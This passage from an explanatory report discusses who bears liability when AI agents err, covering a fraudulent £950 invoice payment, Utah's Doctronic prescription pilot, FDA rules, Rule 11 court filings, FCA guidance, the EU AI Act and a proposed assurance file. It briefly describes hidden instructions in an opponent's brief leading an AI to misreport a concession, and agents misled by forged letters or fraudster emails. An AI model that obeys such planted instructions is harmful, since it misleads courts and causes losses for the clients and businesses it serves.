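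A small business rarely has the power to negotiate its software contracts, which often cap the supplier's liability at a year's fees. If the owner pays £40 a month for the agent, the cap is £480, about half of the £950, and the owner would still have to show that the supplier broke the contract. Insurance may cover more, but a policy that covers an employee being deceived may not cover software being deceived, so the owner should ask the insurer.

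### Medicine

#### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

In Utah's prescription pilot, responsibility for a wrong renewal depends mainly on whether a doctor approved it. An update to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, issued about three months after the launch, states that a licensed practitioner must authorise every request in the pilot's first phase. That practitioner is responsible for the renewal much as for any other prescription. Once the system renews drugs without prior review, an injured patient would have to seek compensation mainly from Doctronic.

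Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for the system, and describes accountability for errors as an open question. The disclaimer may not hold, because courts in many American states refuse to enforce clauses in which patients give up the right to sue for medical negligence. It is uncertain, though, how those courts would treat a company whose software did the prescribing. Doctronic's agreement with the state doesn't settle the matter either, since relaxing a regulator's rules for a trial is different from protecting a company against lawsuits. The company told Politico in January that it had malpractice insurance covering the AI system. If the policy covers the error, the insurance would matter more to an injured patient than the wording of the terms.

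The agreement also shows that responsibility can become less clear as a system gains authority. A doctor who checks a renewal after it has gone out may find a mistake, but didn't make the decision to renew. Before the system moves to that stage, Utah and Doctronic should settle in writing who must contact the patient about a mistake, and how quickly.

#### Whether the tool is a medical device

Utah can waive only its own rules for its AI prescription pilot. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* describes a New England Journal of Medicine article whose authors ask whether the system needs review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a medical device. They also ask whether it conflicts with federal misbranding law, which requires a licensed practitioner to prescribe. The article is not a statement of the FDA's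 position.

The FDA's guidance on software that supports clinical decisions, which the agency revised in January 2026, applies four conditions from federal law. Such software is not a device if it

- does not analyse medical images or signals,
- works from medical information, such as a patient's record,
- gives recommendations to a health professional, and
- lets that professional independently review the basis for them.

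A tool that suggests diagnoses to a doctor and shows its reasons can meet all four criteria. One that examines photographs of moles fails the first. A system that renews prescriptions without a clinician fails the last two, so it can't rely on this exemption. Doctronic might still argue that its system falls outside the definition of a device because renewing an existing prescription is administrative work. That argument is weaker when the system also decides whether the patient can safely continue the medication.

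The fourth condition assumes that a doctor who can review the reasons will do so. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues tested physicians who were free to disagree with an AI that misled them, but the physicians often followed it. A hospital shouldn't treat the exemption as evidence that a tool is safe to use without further checks.

#### The clinician's remaining duty

A doctor who accepts an AI system's advice still owes the patient reasonable care. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, said in 2024 guidance that physicians are responsible for how they use AI. If the system triples a dose because it read a false guideline, a court will ask whether a reasonable doctor would have noticed. The doctor probably would have if the drug was familiar. If the system was instead misled by a forged letter from another hospital, a careful doctor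 might have believed the letter too.

The hospital has its own duties. It chose the system and decided how many cases each doctor must review, and it may be liable for its employees' negligence. A doctor given 72 seconds per case can reasonably object if the hospital blames only the doctor for clicking "approve".

### Why the signer answers for a court filing

Legal practice has the clearest rule of the three sectors. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs or presents a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the filing's legal claims. The rule also applies to people without lawyers, and it makes no exception for text from a junior colleague, a search engine or a language model. If a lawyer breaks the rule, the court will normally hold their firm jointly responsible.

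It makes sense to hold the signer responsible. The signer can look up a case in minutes, whereas the judge and the opponent would each have to repeat the work. The signer also chose the tool, and the company that made it isn't before the court.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. How much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task, and managers must set clear policies and train their staff. The opinion is advisory, but lawyers can be disciplined for breaking the state conduct rules it draws on. In England, the High Court warned in June 2025 that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources. The court also told the profession's leaders to take practical steps, because guidance alone had not been enough.

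Rules on disclosing the use of AI vary more. Some American judges require lawyers to state whether they used it, while the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered requiring a certificate about AI use and decided against it in 2024. A lawyer therefore has to check the rules of the court and the judge before filing. Disclosure doesn't reduce the duty to check the brief itself, and a brief that cites an invented case still breaks Rule 11 even if it discloses the use of AI.

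The signer is also responsible when someone else has misled the tool. Suppose an opponent's brief contains a hidden instruction that makes the lawyer's AI system wrongly report that the opponent has conceded a point. The lawyer repeats this to the court. The opponent may face a penalty, as Elliott did in Connecticut, but the judge will also ask why the lawyer didn't read the brief. The client may suffer first, by losing the motion, and may then have a negligence claim against the lawyer.

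### What financial supervisors expect

The FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) on 23 November. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for an AI system whether they build it or buy it. They have to show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and what controls it needs. The FCA also asks firms to consider whether to accept payments that a customer's agent instructs, and what liabilities they would take on by doing so.

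The guidance advises the bank to consider its liability before accepting an agent's payment, but doesn't settle who bears the loss in the £950 case. A customer can still use the guidance to ask whether the bank knows when an agent is ordering a payment and what limits the bank can enforce. On 30 October the FCA and three other British regulators had also published a joint statement, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing law applies to personal AI agents.

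Banks also have older duties to control their models. In 2011 American supervisors issued guidance that asked banks to list their models, monitor their results and have independent people test them. It defined a model as a method that produces quantitative estimates. That definition fits a credit-scoring model better than a language model that clears an invoice. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority has applied similar principles since May 2024 to banks that use approved internal models to calculate their capital requirements. It expects each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for model risk.

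None of this guidance applies to a furniture maker whose agent pays for timber, although the risk of being misled is the same.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on uses it classifies as high-risk. Most systems that approve invoices or draft legal documents fall outside that category.

| Use | High-risk under the Act? |
|---|---|
| Approving a supplier's invoice | Not listed |
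| Assessing whether a person is creditworthy | Yes |
| Medical software that needs outside assessment as a device | Yes |
| Drafting a brief for a law firm | Not listed |
| Helping a judge research the facts and apply the law | Yes |

A court that uses AI to interpret a brief may therefore have duties that the law firm that filed it does not. The Act excludes purely administrative help, such as sorting files, so how a tool like Brazil's Galileu is classified would depend on how much it contributed to the decision.

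For high-risk systems, the developer must manage risks, test for accuracy and make the system resistant to outsiders who try to change its output. That last duty covers hidden instructions, although it doesn't name them. The organisation using the system must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the organisation controls the input data, it must also make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. This requirement may not exclude a forged letter, because a forgery can be highly relevant.

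The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start of these duties for the listed uses, such as credit assessment, and August 2027 for products such as medical devices. Linklaters' *Payments in 2026* reports that the European Commission then suggested delaying the high-risk regime to December 2027. An organisation with a system in one of these classes should confirm which date the EU adopted, because it may already be in breach if it relies on the later date by mistake.

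### The assurance file

After a loss, the bank, the insurer, a regulator or a court will ask what the system could do and who allowed it. An organisation should be able to answer from a single file, written before the loss and updated whenever the system changes. The file has six parts.

| Part | What it should show | Who must keep or do something like it | For everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority granted | Each decision the system may make, with its limits, permitted payees and expiry date | Regulated UK financial firms, which the FCA expects to understand a system's autonomy | Good practice |
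| Inputs allowed | Every source the system reads, and who can write to it | Users of high-risk systems in the EU, but only as to the quality of data they control | Good practice |
| Tests passed | The cases, failures, date and version tested | Developers of high-risk systems in the EU, makers of medical devices that need review, and banks under model-risk rules | Good practice |
| Checks in force | Each external check and human review, and who can switch it off | Regulated UK financial firms and users of high-risk systems in the EU, in general terms | Good practice |
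| Logs | What the system read, requested and did | Users of high-risk systems in the EU, for at least six months | Good practice, though tax and accounting law covers the payment itself |
| Named person | Who accepted the remaining risk and can stop the system | UK banks under model-risk rules. The signer of a filing and the prescriber of a drug are already responsible for their own decisions | Good practice |

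No AI-specific rule in the table requires an ordinary company outside finance to keep these records for an agent that pays its invoices. The company should keep them anyway, because without them it may be unable to prove what it authorised. Ashfords recommends recording the instruction, the permissions in force, the information the agent relied on, any warning signs, and why the agent did or didn't ask for confirmation. Ashfords wrote this advice for companies that sell payment agents, so a buyer should ask for a contract term that gives it access to those records.

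The AI Act's six-month minimum period for keeping logs is too short for a payment dispute. UK customers have up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment, and a claim for breach of contract in England can usually start up to six years after the breach. The company could keep the limits, approvals and payment records for six years and delete the full text of routine emails sooner. If a dispute begins, the company should stop deleting anything connected with it.

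The named person needs authority, including the power to suspend the agent. An accounts assistant without that power would only be there to take the blame. In a company of 50 people, the finance director is a better choice, with a deputy to cover holidays. In RUSI's very small business, the owner is the only candidate.

With such a file, that owner could show the bank an agreed limit, dated before the fraud, that allowed the agent to pay only confirmed suppliers, and a log showing that the new account number arrived in the fraudster's email. This would be good evidence that the payment went beyond the agent's authority. But the same file could hurt the owner if it showed that somebody had switched off the account check in March to clear a backlog. A bank could fairly use that to argue gross negligence, so the file protects only an owner who keeps to the limits in it.
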